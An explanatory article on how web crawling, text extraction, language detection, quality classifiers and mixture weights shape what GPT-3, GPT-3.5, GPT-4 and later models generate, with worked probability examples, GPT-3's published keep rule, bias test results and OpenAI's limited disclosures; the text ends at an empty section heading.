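# Foundation models as filtered views of the internet: how the choice of training text shapes what GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and later models generate

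## What a model learns from its training text, and what a filter changes

A foundation model is trained on a broad body of data and can then be adapted to many tasks. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind early versions of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, are foundation models for text. Such models learn to write by imitating existing text, much of it from the web. In *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, a report for Mozilla, Baack (2024) doubts the popular claim that they trained on nearly the entire internet. At least 30 of the 47 text-generating models from 2019 to October 2023 that Baack reviewed used a filtered version of Common Crawl, a public archive that holds only a sample of the web. A filter here means any rule for deciding which documents, or parts of documents, enter the training set.

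### Predicting the next token

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its calculations, so that the token that does come next would have received a slightly higher probability. It repeats this for every token in the training set. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose data and code are all public, and whose pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens.

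Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives, one token at a time. It may well continue a question with four more questions, because many web pages are lists of questions. As Baack notes, base models do not reliably follow instructions and readily reproduce biased or unverified material. Developers therefore add post-training, which covers all training after pretraining. In one common form, the model learns to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning). In another, people rate several answers to the same prompt, and training shifts the model towards the answers they rate highly (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). The stages have become less distinct. Ettinger and colleagues insert a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens between pretraining and post-training, and deliberately include instructions and worked reasoning in it. The model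 they release as a base model has therefore already been trained on a good deal of text in the style of an assistant.

Pretraining pulls a model towards the proportions of its training text, and the reason lies in how it measures error. If the model gave probability m to the token that occurred, the loss for that token is −log m. Suppose that in the training text a certain phrase continues with "tea" in 70 cases out of 100 and with "coffee" in the other 30, and that the model gives "tea" the probability a. Its average loss is then

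−0.7 log a − 0.3 log(1 − a).

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.693 at a = 0.5 and 0.765 at a = 0.9. Its minimum is 0.611, at exactly a = 0.7. A model that always predicts the more common word has a higher loss than one that matches the frequencies.

The same holds for whole documents, since the probability of a document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Write q for the distribution of the training text and m for that of the model. The average loss, called the cross-entropy, splits into two terms:

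H(q, m) = H(q) + KL(q‖m).

H(q) is the unpredictability of the text, which no model can reduce. KL(q‖m), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model is from the text. It is never negative, and it is zero only when m and q are the same. Lowering the cross-entropy therefore means moving m towards q. A real model has limited capacity and never reaches q, but each training step moves it in that direction. The formula doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so if a false sentence is twice as common in the training text as its correction, the loss is lowest for a model that makes the false sentence twice as probable as the correction.

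### From a web page to a training example

What the model learns then depends on what q contains. A thread on a small gardening forum illustrates what has to happen before a model trains on a piece of text.

Before a web page can become training text, a crawler has to fetch it. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives web pages, had a database of about 25 billion web addresses in August 2023, according to Baack, and fetched three to five billion of them per crawl. It chooses largely by harmonic centrality, a score that is higher when more sites link to a site, directly or through other sites, with shorter chains of links counting for more. The score determines whether a site is included and how many of its pages are. A forum that few other sites link to may be left out, and Baack concludes that sites of digitally marginalised communities are less likely to be included. Some sites, including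 The New York Times and Facebook, block the crawler from most or all of their pages. The crawler also runs from the United States, so a site with several language versions may serve it the English one.

Common Crawl's November 2026 archive holds 2.2 billion pages. Its June 2026 archive covers 33.6 million registered domains and includes 479 million new addresses (Common Crawl, *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026). It is hard to say what share of the web this represents. Even the share of a single website is difficult to determine, partly because the crawler returns less and less often to pages that seldom change (Common Crawl, 2026). Common Crawl's main crawl engineer told Baack that the archive's share of the whole web is "very, very small".

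Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), who work at Common Crawl, model this partial view mathematically in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*. They treat each crawl as a draw from an urn whose contents keep changing. A fraction κ of the urn is a permanent core of well-linked addresses that every crawl includes. The rest is a shell of short-lived addresses, and each crawl catches only a fraction c of them. The core's share of any one crawl is then κ / (κ + (1 − κ)c), which is always more than κ. For example, using invented values, if the core is 10% of the urn and each crawl catches 30% of the shell, the core makes up 27% of the crawl. A later filter cannot recover pages that the crawler never fetched.

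If the gardening thread is in the archive, a program next has to extract its text from the HTML, leaving out menus and buttons. Common Crawl supplies a ready-made plain-text version, but *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) notes that custom extraction gives significantly better text. Before this step, the crawler has already cut off very long pages at 5 MiB (1 MiB until March 2025).

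The next step is language detection. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), which describes small models for personal devices, keeps a document only if a detector gives English a score of at least 0.65. Detectors make more mistakes than such a threshold suggests. In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) had speakers label lines of web text in 109 languages, then tested eight popular detectors on this dataset and five others. No detector did well on every kind of text. For many smaller languages, the detectors had learned mostly from religious writing, and one of them tends to pick out religious pages when it sorts the web. Even within English, detectors do worse on social media and non-standard varieties, so a filter can discard an English thread that is full of dialect.

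Developers then filter documents using simple rules about length, repetition and the proportion of symbols. *MobileLLM-R2* drops documents with fewer than 50 words or more than 100,000. Developers also remove duplicates, because repeated text makes models worse and leads them to memorise passages. In *MobileLLM-R2*, deduplication removed 11.6% of the tokens, mostly because several of its source collections were differently filtered versions of the same Common Crawl pages.

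The surviving thread next goes to a classifier, a small model that gives each document a score. Ettinger and colleagues trained theirs with chatbot conversations, instruction data and plain-language explanations from the Reddit forum ELI5 as examples of "good" text, and a sample of general web text as examples of "bad" text. A high score therefore means that a page resembles a helpful answer. They also sorted the web text into 24 topics and split each topic into 20 quality tiers, making 480 bins.

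The last choice is the mixture weights, the share of training examples that each source or topic supplies. Ettinger and colleagues trained many tiny models of 30 million parameters on different mixtures, fitted a formula that predicts test results from the weights, and used it to find the mixture with the best predicted result. That mixture contained far more science and software than the web does. In trials with larger models, it improved the average result, though 13 of 54 tasks got worse. Optimising for coding or mathematics tests instead produced different mixtures, so the best weights depend on which tests are chosen.

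A smaller collection that Ettinger and colleagues built from academic PDF files shows the combined effect of such steps most clearly. Of the 238 million documents they started with, 160 million remained after extraction and a check for English and spam. Removing near-duplicates reduced the total to 156 million, removing documents with sensitive personal information reduced it to 148 million, and a last set of rules reduced it to 108 million. These steps removed more than half of the documents, mostly papers from academic sites, before any weighting.

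### A filter as a keep probability

*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) divides every selection method into a utility function, which scores each document, and a selection mechanism, which uses the score to decide whether to keep it. The mechanism can be a threshold, such as keeping everything above 0.9, or it can be probabilistic, as in OpenAI's filter for GPT-3, where a document with a higher score was more likely to be kept.

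Both kinds fit one description. Let p(x) be the share of document x in the raw collection and k(x) the probability that the filter keeps it. A threshold is the case in which k is always 0 or 1. The training distribution is then

q(x) = k(x)p(x) / Z,

where Z, the sum of k(x)p(x) over all documents, is the fraction of the collection that survives.

An invented collection of 1,000 pages shows what this does to the proportions.

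| Kind of page | Pages before | Keep rate | Pages after | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shops and advertising | 600 | 10% | 60 | 60% | 22.2% |
| Forum threads | 300 | 40% | 120 | 30% | 44.4% |
| Reference articles | 100 | 90% | 90 | 10% | 33.3% |
| All pages | 1,000 | 27% | 270 | 100% | 100% |

The filter removed most of the forum threads, but their share rose by half. A kind of page gains share when its keep rate is above the average rate Z, here 27%, and loses share when it is below. Only the ratios between keep rates matter, so the last column would be the same if the filter had kept half as many pages of every kind. Readers can therefore infer little about what a model will write from knowing only that its developer "removed 90% of the web".

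The formula also covers mixture weights if k can exceed 1 and count repetitions. Including each surviving reference article three times would raise those articles from 33.3% to 60% of the training text. Ettinger and colleagues do something similar within each topic, in one example discarding the lowest-scoring 40% of the text and repeating the top 5% seven times. The formula does not cover steps that change a document instead of selecting it, such as extraction or the deletion of single lines.

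### What the filter does to an answer

Users of a model rarely care about its distribution over whole documents. They supply an opening and want to know what follows. So split a document into a prompt x and a continuation y. The filter sees both, and the training distribution is q(x, y) = k(x, y)p(x, y)/Z. To get the probability of y once x is fixed, divide by the total for all documents that begin with x. The factors p(x) and Z appear above and below the line and drop out, which leaves

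q(y|x) = k(x, y)p(y|x) / K(x),

where K(x) is the average keep rate of documents that begin with x. For a given prompt K(x) is a constant, so q(y|x) is proportional to k(x, y)p(y|x).

If k depends only on the prompt, it is the same for every continuation and equals K(x), so it cancels and q(y|x) = p(y|x). Suppose 1,000 forum pages open with the same beginner's question, and 700 continue with a helpful reply and 300 with an insult. A filter that penalizes their topic and keeps only a random tenth of them leaves about 70 helpful replies and 30 insults. The proportions stay about the same, but the model has fewer examples to learn them from, so the standard error of the estimated share of insults rises from 1.4 to 4.6 percentage points.

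A filter that responds to tone changes the mix of replies. If it keeps 90% of 700 pages with helpful replies and 10% of 300 pages with insults, 630 and 30 remain. Insults fall from 30% of the continuations to 4.5%, although nobody instructed the model to be polite. The filter multiplies the odds of a helpful reply against an insulting one by 9, the ratio of the keep rates, which raises them from 7:3 to 21:1.

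Real filters nearly always read the whole document, so the keep rate k seldom depends on the prompt alone. Weighting documents by topic comes close to this case, because an opening usually reveals the topic. When the opening is ambiguous, the weights change the mix of continuations. If half the pages that begin "The python" are about snakes and half are about programming, and a developer triples the weight of software pages, then programming makes up 75% of the continuations. The distribution of continuations within each topic stays the same. A filter causes more trouble when its score correlates with a feature its makers did not consider, such as dialect, because continuations with that feature then become rarer too. Developers can partly correct a known distortion by giving more weight to the remaining documents, as OpenAI did for its image generator DALL·E 2, but reweighting cannot restore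 documents with a keep rate of zero.

### Choosing data, post-training and prompting

A developer can steer a model's output by choosing the training text or by post-training, and anyone who uses the model can steer it by prompting. In the notation above, choosing the data changes q, the target of pretraining. Post-training changes m, the model that pretraining produces. Prompting changes only x.

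Post-training on human ratings resembles filtering. The usual method rewards the model for highly rated answers and penalises it for moving away from its starting point. The best trade-off makes the new probability of an answer proportional to m(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), where m(y|x) is the answer's probability under the starting model, r is the rating and β is the strength of the penalty. The exponential plays the same role as the keep rate k(x, y), since in both cases somebody's judgement of a text multiplies its probability. But raters judge what the model writes in reply to prompts, whereas a filter is applied to pages that people wrote for other purposes. A developer can also target a narrow fault far more easily with ratings than with a filter.

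The methods also differ in how long they take to change. The 32-billion-parameter model in *Olmo 3* took about 56 days to train on a cluster of 1,024 processors. Pretraining, midtraining and an extension to longer texts took about 47 of those days, and post-training took about nine. To change a filter, a developer has to repeat most of the 47 days. A user can simply write a new prompt, but it can only draw on what training has put into the model.

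### Where the formula stops

A trained model can generate text with a keep rate of zero, even though the formula gives such text a probability of zero. The model learns regularities across many documents and applies them to openings and continuations that occurred in none of them. As a practical rule, Albalak and colleagues say that a model will generally do well on unseen text of a kind that is common in its training set. A filter that removes every page of insults still leaves novels, dictionary entries and court reports, from which a model can assemble an insult that was not in its training text. Filtering makes some outputs less likely and others harder for the model to get right, and only experiments can show how much harder.

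*Want to predict/explain/control the output of GPT-4?*, a post on the forum LessWrong published on 15 March 2023, just after the model's release, uses a case of this kind. It takes the scene in Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar* in which Caesar decides to go to the Senate, where his murderers are waiting, and rewrites his last line so that he stays at home. The original play offers no continuation to copy. The post argues that to predict what GPT-4 will write next, one should study Shakespeare's plays, Early Modern English and the politics of the late Roman Republic rather than the transformer, the type of neural network GPT-4 uses. This relies on the cross-entropy argument above. As the loss falls, the model approaches the distribution of its data, so in the limit anyone who knows the data's regularities can predict the model. The post therefore recommends asking an expert on the subject of the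 prompt, though it grants that knowledge of transformers is the better guide to behaviour across all prompts taken together.

Several replies support this from experience. One commenter reports that GPT-3's odd habits make sense after reading some Common Crawl text. The model sometimes repeated a paragraph or put a vague fragment on its own line, and the raw text is full of the same faults, which come from careless conversion of HTML. The conversion step, which is not usually thought of as a choice of content, therefore affected what the model wrote. The same commenter adds that the model did not reason step by step unprompted because most answers on the internet do not show their working. Its weakness at rhymes and puns, however, came from how its makers had split text into tokens, which knowledge of poetry would not have revealed.

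The most serious objection concerns post-training. Another commenter points out that GPT-4 went through supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, which had a large effect on the responses of earlier models. If OpenAI published the data for those stages, it would often be considerably more useful for prediction than the pretraining text. As the commenter says, this is consistent with the central idea, since example answers and ratings are also training data, but it changes which data someone needs to know to predict a response. A scholar of Shakespeare can say how Caesar would talk, but has no way of knowing whether raters preferred short scenes or happy endings.

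The same commenter also questions whether low loss implies close imitation. Suppose a model could detect when a text had less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of being from its training set, and in those cases put 99% of its probability on a nonsense token. This would raise its average training loss by at most 0.00001 × −log(0.01), or about 0.000046. A model can thus match its training text almost perfectly on average and still behave quite differently on unfamiliar input. The commenter did not think this mattered much for the models of 2023, but the point is mathematically sound and weakens any argument that rests on the limit alone.

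The post also relies on a weak premise that the replies mostly leave unchallenged. It treats knowledge of the data as equivalent to knowledge of the world, on the grounds that GPT-4 "has read approximately everything ever written". This is hard to accept given what Common Crawl's own engineers report about their archive, and filters narrow the text further. The substitution does little harm for Shakespeare, because his plays and the commentary on them appear on thousands of well-linked sites in clean, standard text. But an expert on a language that the detectors mistake for another, or on a community whose forums the crawler seldom reaches, would know a great deal about the world and much less about what the model will write.

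## GPT-3: a web crawl re-sampled to resemble pages that Reddit users linked to

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, is the best-documented ancestor of GPT-3.5. It is a base model with 175 billion parameters, and most of its training text came from Common Crawl. OpenAI's filter scored each crawled page by how closely it resembled a few reference collections, chiefly a set of pages that Reddit users had linked to. OpenAI published the filter's formula, so readers can easily calculate its effect on a page with a given score.

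### WebText: pages with at least 3 karma

OpenAI had assembled this set of pages, WebText, for GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2. Its developers first tried raw Common Crawl text and found much of it unintelligible. Other researchers had dealt with the same problem by using only the crawled documents most similar to the test they wanted their model to pass. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, preferred not to assume which tasks the model would face. They wanted pages that people had chosen, but paying people to go through a whole crawl would have been far too expensive. Instead, they used Reddit, where users post links and vote on them, and took every outbound link that had received at least 3 karma (roughly upvotes minus downvotes).

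That gave 45 million links. After text extraction, deduplication and some cleaning, WebText held just over 8 million documents and 40 GB of text. It included no links from after December 2017. The developers also removed every Wikipedia page, because many language tests draw on Wikipedia and the overlap would have made results hard to interpret.

A Reddit score of three karma is a weak signal of a page's quality. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) treats it as a sign that users found the link interesting, whether educational or funny. The quality of GPT-2's output depended heavily on how much text WebText had on a subject. About half of its samples were reasonable on well-represented subjects such as Brexit, Miley Cyrus and *The Lord of the Rings*, but it could do badly on highly technical ones.

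Karma also depends on who reads the forum where a link appears. A page of abuse can earn 3 karma from people who enjoy it. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a study of abusive text in language models and their training data, used an automatic detector that rated 4.3% of WebText documents as toxic, even though OpenAI had excluded links from a list of offensive forums. In OpenWebText, an independent imitation of WebText, the figure was 2.1%. OpenAI had not released the addresses of WebText's pages, so the study traced their origins through the documents that the two collections share, of which there are at least 2.3 million. At least 63,000 of these had appeared on forums that Reddit has banned or quarantined. Of the shared documents from news sites with a reliability rating, at least 12% came from sites with low or mixed ratings. The detector relies heavily on individual words, so it misses subtle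 hostility and flags some harmless text, but the forum counts don't depend on it.

### The classifier and the cut from 45 terabytes

OpenAI used WebText to teach a classifier what good text looks like, and used a longer version of WebText as training text for GPT-3. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*) started from 41 monthly Common Crawl archives covering 2016 to 2019, totaling 45 TB of compressed plain text. The classifier's positive examples came from WebText, Wikipedia and a collection of web books. Its negative examples were unfiltered Common Crawl pages, including good ones.

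The classifier split each page into words, used a hash function to assign each word to one of a fixed number of slots, and counted the words in each slot. Logistic regression then multiplied each count by a learned weight, added the results and converted the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Word order did not affect the score, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" would have scored the same.

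The score has a precise meaning in the ideal case. Suppose the classifier learns from equal numbers of positive and negative examples, which is how *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes the more recent use of such filters. Let r(x) be the probability of page x in the reference collections and p(x) its probability in the raw crawl. A perfect classifier would then output

s(x) = r(x) / (r(x) + p(x)).

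A score of 0.9 means such a page is nine times as common in the reference collections as in the crawl, and 0.5 means it is equally common in both. The classifier measures only how much a page resembles the reference collections, so it can give a low score to an accurate page on a subject that Reddit users seldom link to and a high score to a false page in the style of a popular news site.

After filtering and deduplication, 570 GB remained, or about 400 billion tokens. That is 1.3% of the original 45 TB if both figures refer to compressed text, as they almost certainly do. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) lists the longer version of WebText at 96 GB and 22.9 billion tokens, or 4.2 bytes per token. At that rate, 400 billion tokens would fill about 1.7 TB uncompressed. Deduplication shrank the data by only 10% on average, so the classifier must have kept roughly 1.4% of the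 text and accounts for nearly all of the reduction.

Another filter, meant to keep test questions out of the training text, partly failed. The developers searched the text for any run of 13 words that also occurred in a test, and cut that run along with 200 characters around it. A bug made the program miss many overlaps in long documents such as books. By the time Brown and colleagues found the error, retraining the model would have cost too much, so they left out the results of several tests that the training text contained almost in full.

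### The keep rule

OpenAI did not simply discard every page below a certain score. For each page, a program drew a random number and kept the page if

np.random.pareto(9) > 1 − score.

NumPy, the Python library that supplies this function, draws from a Pareto distribution shifted to start at zero, also known as the Lomax distribution. The detail matters, because the classical Pareto distribution starts at 1. Its draws would practically always exceed 1 − score, and the filter would keep everything. For the shifted version, the probability that a draw exceeds x is (1 + x)^(−9). Putting 1 − s in place of x gives the probability of keeping a page with score s:

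k(s) = (2 − s)^(−9).

| Score | Calculation | Probability of keeping the page | Pages kept out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1^(−9) | 1 | 1,000 |
| 0.9 | 1.1^(−9) | 0.42 | 424 |
| 0.5 | 1.5^(−9) | 0.026 | 26 |
| 0 | 2^(−9) | 0.002 | 2 |

A page with a score of 0.9 was about 16 times as likely to be kept as one with a score of 0.5, and over 200 times as likely as one with a score of 0.

The developers kept some low-scoring pages so that the training text would include documents unlike the reference collections. The rule keeps only about two in a thousand pages that score 0, but these pages can be so numerous that the kept ones add up. In an invented crawl of 100,000 pages, where 97,000 score 0 and 3,000 score 0.9, the rule keeps about 189 of the former and 1,272 of the latter. That is 1.5% of the crawl, close to GPT-3's figure. Low scorers make up 13% of the kept pages, whereas a fixed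 threshold of 0.5 would remove them all.

Even a small amount of text left in after filtering can affect what a model can do. OpenAI tried to remove all non-English text from GPT-2's training data, but about 10 MB of French remained, or 0.025% of WebText. According to Brown and colleagues, GPT-2 translated between French and English better than one would expect from a model trained without French. Radford and colleagues give examples showing that some of the French was in English pages that quoted a phrase and gave its meaning, and a filter that keeps or removes whole documents misses such passages.

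The developers chose the exponent 9, which they call α, so that the scores of the surviving crawl pages would have about the same distribution as the scores of WebText documents. This shifts the crawl strongly towards WebText but doesn't make it a copy, because two collections can have the same scores and contain quite different text. To reproduce the reference collections exactly, a filter would have to keep pages in proportion to r(x)/p(x), which in the ideal case equals s/(1 − s). A page scoring 0.9 would then be 9 times as likely to survive as one scoring 0.5, while GPT-3's rule makes it 16 times as likely. Between 0.9 and 0.99, the exact method would raise the keep rate elevenfold, while GPT-3's rule only doubles it.

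Brown and colleagues cite lower loss on a range of text samples from outside the training distribution as evidence that the filter worked. They give no figures and published no comparison of models trained on differently filtered text.

### The mixture weights

GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens from five sources. The filtered crawl was by far the largest, but the developers sampled the sources they considered better more often than their size alone would dictate, accepting a little overfitting as a result. One source, WebText2, extends WebText with links from January to October 2018, selected under the same 3-karma rule. Two others, Books1 and Books2, are collections of books from the internet.

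| Source | Tokens (billions) | Share of all tokens | Share of training | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 | 82% | 60% | 0.44 |
| WebText2 | 19 | 4% | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 | 2% | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 | 11% | 8% | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 | 0.6% | 3% | 3.4 |

The training shares add up to 101% because of rounding. WebText2 made up about 4% of the available tokens but 22% of the tokens GPT-3 trained on, nearly six times its natural share. Its published size of 19 billion tokens is probably too low. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, and 22% of that is 66 billion, which would be 3.5 passes through 19 billion tokens, not the reported 2.9. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* gives WebText2's size as 22.9 billion tokens, which matches the 2.9 passes and raises its natural share to 4.6%.

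Filtering kept 1.3% of the original 45 TB crawl, and GPT-3 went through 44% of what remained, so it trained on about 0.6% of the original. Pages that Reddit users linked to supplied 22% of the training examples. Another 60% came from crawl pages selected for their similarity to WebText and the other reference collections. Reddit votes therefore helped to choose about four fifths of GPT-3's training text, which reflects the preferences of a user base that, as *RealToxicityPrompts* points out, skews male.

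This mixture affected which kinds of text GPT-3 predicts badly. In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2020) assembled 825 GiB of English text from 22 sources, including court opinions, patents, research papers and chat logs. Because some kinds of text are harder for any model to predict, they compared GPT-3's loss on each source with that of a much smaller model trained on the Pile. GPT-3 did poorly on several sources, including academic writing. This is consistent with a training set of popular web pages, pages resembling them, and books. The result doesn't isolate the classifier's effect, because raw Common Crawl may also contain little academic writing. GPT-3 could also write plausible computer code although nobody had deliberately collected code for it, so the ordinary web pages left after filtering must have contained enough.

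### What the bias tests still found

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 for stereotypes about gender, race and religion. For gender, they gave it openings such as "The detective was a" for 388 occupations and compared the probability that a male word, such as "man", came next with the probability of a female word. The male word was more probable for 83% of the occupations, including legislator, banker and sheriff. The female word was more probable for nurse, receptionist and housekeeper.

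*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* also reports the average, over all occupations, of the logarithm of the ratio of female to male probability. It was −1.11, so if the logarithms are natural, male words were typically about three times as probable as female ones. When "competent" was added before the occupation, as in "the competent detective", the average fell to −2.14, and male words became about 8.5 times as probable. With "incompetent" it was −1.15, almost the same as with no adjective.

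In longer samples, the model described women by their looks more often than it did men. The developers generated 800 short texts for each of several openings, such as "She was very", and counted the descriptive words. "Beautiful" occurred 158 times with female pronouns, compared with an average of about 24 for all the words counted. The words most skewed towards men were more varied and included "large", "lazy" and "fantastic".

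Results were more favourable on one gender test, in which the model had to identify the person a pronoun referred to in sentences like one about an advisor who met an advisee "because she wanted to get advice". The largest GPT-3 model was right 64% of the time, more often than any smaller version. When the pronoun referred to the person named by occupation, it did better with female pronouns (82%) than with male ones (77%), while nearly all the smaller versions did better with male pronouns. Brown and colleagues take this as preliminary evidence that larger models make fewer mistakes of this kind.

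For race, the developers generated texts from openings such as "The Asian man was very" and used a sentiment dictionary to score how positive or negative the accompanying words were. Across seven model sizes, "Asian" had the highest score in three and "Black" the lowest in five, and the gaps narrowed only slightly in larger models. The method has a serious weakness, which the developers acknowledge. A text about slavery contains many negative words whatever its attitude, and the openings forced the model to write about race.

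The tests on religion had a similar design. Words such as "mosque" and "prophet" predictably occurred more often with Islam than with other religions, but so did "violent", "terrorism" and "terrorist", which were all among the 40 words most strongly associated with Islam. The ten words most strongly associated with Christianity included "ignorant" and "judgmental".

Brown and colleagues conclude that "internet-trained models have internet-scale biases". The tests show that the filter did not remove these associations, but not whether it weakened or strengthened them, because OpenAI did not test a comparable model trained on the unfiltered crawl. There was little reason to expect a large reduction. A filter makes an association rarer only if it keeps pages that contain the association less often than similar pages that don't. GPT-3's classifier gave higher scores to pages whose vocabulary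 resembled that of WebText, Wikipedia and books, and a competent news report linking Islam with terrorism has much the same vocabulary as other competent news reports.

### When stricter filtering makes a model worse

OpenAI never published a test of other values of α. Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, ran one on a smaller scale. GPT-3's classifier and data were not public, so Gao used a similar classifier, trained to tell an open imitation of WebText from raw Common Crawl, together with the same keep rule. A larger α makes the filter stricter. The Pile's developers had already measured how much of their Common Crawl text survived at each setting with this type of classifier:

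| α | Share kept | Keep rate for a page with score 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.9% | 50% |
| 2 | 36.5% | 25% |
| 3 | 23.9% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 16.7% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 12.4% | 3.1% |
| 6 | 9.7% | 1.6% |
| 7 | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| 8 | 6.9% | 0.4% |
| 9 | 6.0% | 0.2% |

At α = 1, a page with the lowest possible score still has an even chance of being kept. The measured share kept, 58.9%, is not much higher, so most of the crawl must have scored low. Gao and colleagues used α = 3 for the Pile because it left as much text as they needed. At α = 9, the value used for GPT-3, their classifier kept 6% of the text, about four times the share kept for GPT-3. They had trained it on different positive examples, extracted the text from the HTML more carefully and included only English pages, and any of these differences could have raised the scores.

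Gao trained 1.3-billion-parameter models at α = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8. A stricter filter normally leaves less text to train on, so Gao processed more of the raw crawl at the stricter settings to give every model 40 GB of filtered text. This separated the effect of stricter filtering from the effect of having less data. Gao then ran the models on 13 tests, including common-sense questions, reading comprehension and biomedical questions, without giving them any examples or further training.

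As the filter became stricter, average accuracy first rose and then fell. Some tests showed no clear trend, and on some the models barely beat chance. Most of the others followed the same pattern as the average, and the model with the strictest filter was almost never the best on any test. The turning point differed from test to test. Accuracy dropped especially suddenly on PubmedQA, which asks about summaries of biomedical papers.

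Gao attributes the decline to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people use it as a target. The classifier's score only approximates quality. Good pages tend to score higher than bad ones, so mild filtering helps. Severe filtering increasingly selects pages for superficial features that raise the score, and discards good text of kinds that are rare in the classifier's positive examples.

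A second experiment tested the last part of this explanation. Gao trained another classifier to recognise text resembling books and measured the share of such text in each filtered set. The share stayed about level until the filter was discarding some 60% of the crawl, and then fell sharply. If the filter had been selecting good writing in general, the share should have risen as the filter became stricter, because low-quality web pages look nothing like books. Text resembling biomedical abstracts also declined, starting when the filter was less strict. In both cases the decline began before accuracy dropped on the related test. For books, accuracy began to drop when the filter was discarding about 20 percentage points more of the crawl.

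The argument depends heavily on this second result, because the version of Goodhart's law that Gao cites does not by itself imply a decline. In that version, known as regressional, the score equals true quality plus an unrelated error. If both follow a normal distribution with the same spread, a page whose score is 2 units above average is on average 1 unit above average in quality, and a page whose score is 4 units above average is on average 2 units above in quality. Stricter selection brings diminishing returns, but the pages kept are still better on average. Something else must happen for a model to become worse, plausibly the loss of whole kinds of text. A training set can become less useful even as its average page improves if the pages become too similar.

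The experiment does not show that OpenAI filtered GPT-3's text too strictly. By Gao's calculation, GPT-3's filter discarded about 98.7% of the crawl, compared with 93% at the experiment's strictest setting. But GPT-3's classifier also had books and Wikipedia among its positive examples, and OpenAI added books separately, at 16% of the training mixture, which would have made up for some of what the classifier removed. Gao's models were more than a hundred times smaller than GPT-3, and the published error bars cover only variation between test questions, not between training runs. Gao expects the best setting to change with the classifier, the data and the task.

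## GPT-3.5 and GPT-4: what OpenAI disclosed, and what post-training changed

OpenAI published the rule it used to decide which documents to keep for GPT-3, along with the mixture weights and the size of each source, but it published none of these for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. It was more open about post-training, and for GPT-4 it released several comparisons between the base model and the finished model. These show where the answers users receive differ from the text the model first learned to predict, and where they still resemble it.

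### GPT-3.5: a blend of text and code

OpenAI described the training data for the GPT-3.5 family of models in one sentence of an index for researchers, which it has since taken down. According to a copy on the page *GPT-3.5*, the models learned from "a blend of text and code from before Q4 2021". The family began with code-davinci-002, a base model suited to completing programs. OpenAI trained it further to follow instructions, producing text-davinci-002, and then improved that model into text-davinci-003 and the chat model gpt-3.5-turbo. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-3.5 Turbo* gives the chat model's knowledge cutoff as 1 September 2021. OpenAI said only that it had trained a later variant "similarly" to its predecessors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases new language model InstructGPT-3.5*.

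Including code was a real change, since nobody had deliberately collected code for GPT-3. OpenAI has not named GPT-3.5's sources or given their sizes, weights or filters. GPT-3.5 may well have been trained on much of GPT-3's web text, which was filtered to favor pages resembling those that Reddit users linked to, but OpenAI has not confirmed this.

### GPT-4: one filter described

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) identifies the sources of the pretraining text only as publicly available data, "such as internet data", and data licensed from other companies. OpenAI declines to give further details of how it built the dataset, or of the model's size, hardware and training method. Nearly all of the pretraining data dates from before the end of September 2021. Most of it is in English, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a companion document on the model's risks.

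To improve mathematical reasoning, OpenAI added practice questions from two sets of mathematics problems, MATH and GSM-8K, to GPT-4's training text, though they made up a tiny fraction of it. Parts of a large test collection called BIG-bench got in by accident. OpenAI also checked whether the exams it used for testing had leaked into the training text, by taking three random runs of 50 characters from each question and searching for them. It found a match for 39% of the questions in a law-school admission test, 73% in a US history exam and 92% in an English literature exam, but for none in the bar exam. The method can produce false matches, and a match may be only a well-known passage that the question quotes. Still, the figures suggest that the training text contained a good deal of exam material.

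OpenAI describes one content filter, which it applied before pretraining. It used its own classifiers and a word list to remove documents that were highly likely to contain "inappropriate erotic content". It has not published the classifiers' thresholds, the word list or the number of documents removed. It acknowledges that such classifiers make more mistakes on text about some groups than others. In its example, a classifier may mark a harmless love story as unsafe if the characters are queer but not if they are heterosexual.

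OpenAI writes that it reduced "certain kinds of content" that break its usage policies and gives erotic text as an example, so it may have filtered other kinds too. Any such filters did not remove everything dangerous. An early version of GPT-4, trained to follow instructions but with few safety measures, could still produce hate speech and help plan attacks when testers pushed it.

Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024), a scorecard that grades developers on openness, gave GPT-4 a point on only two of its ten training-data indicators, for describing how OpenAI curated the data and how it filtered out harmful content. Both points rest on the section of the system card that describes the erotic-text filter. GPT-4 scored zero for disclosure of the data's size, its sources, the people who created it and the rules for selecting it.

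### The dispute over secrecy

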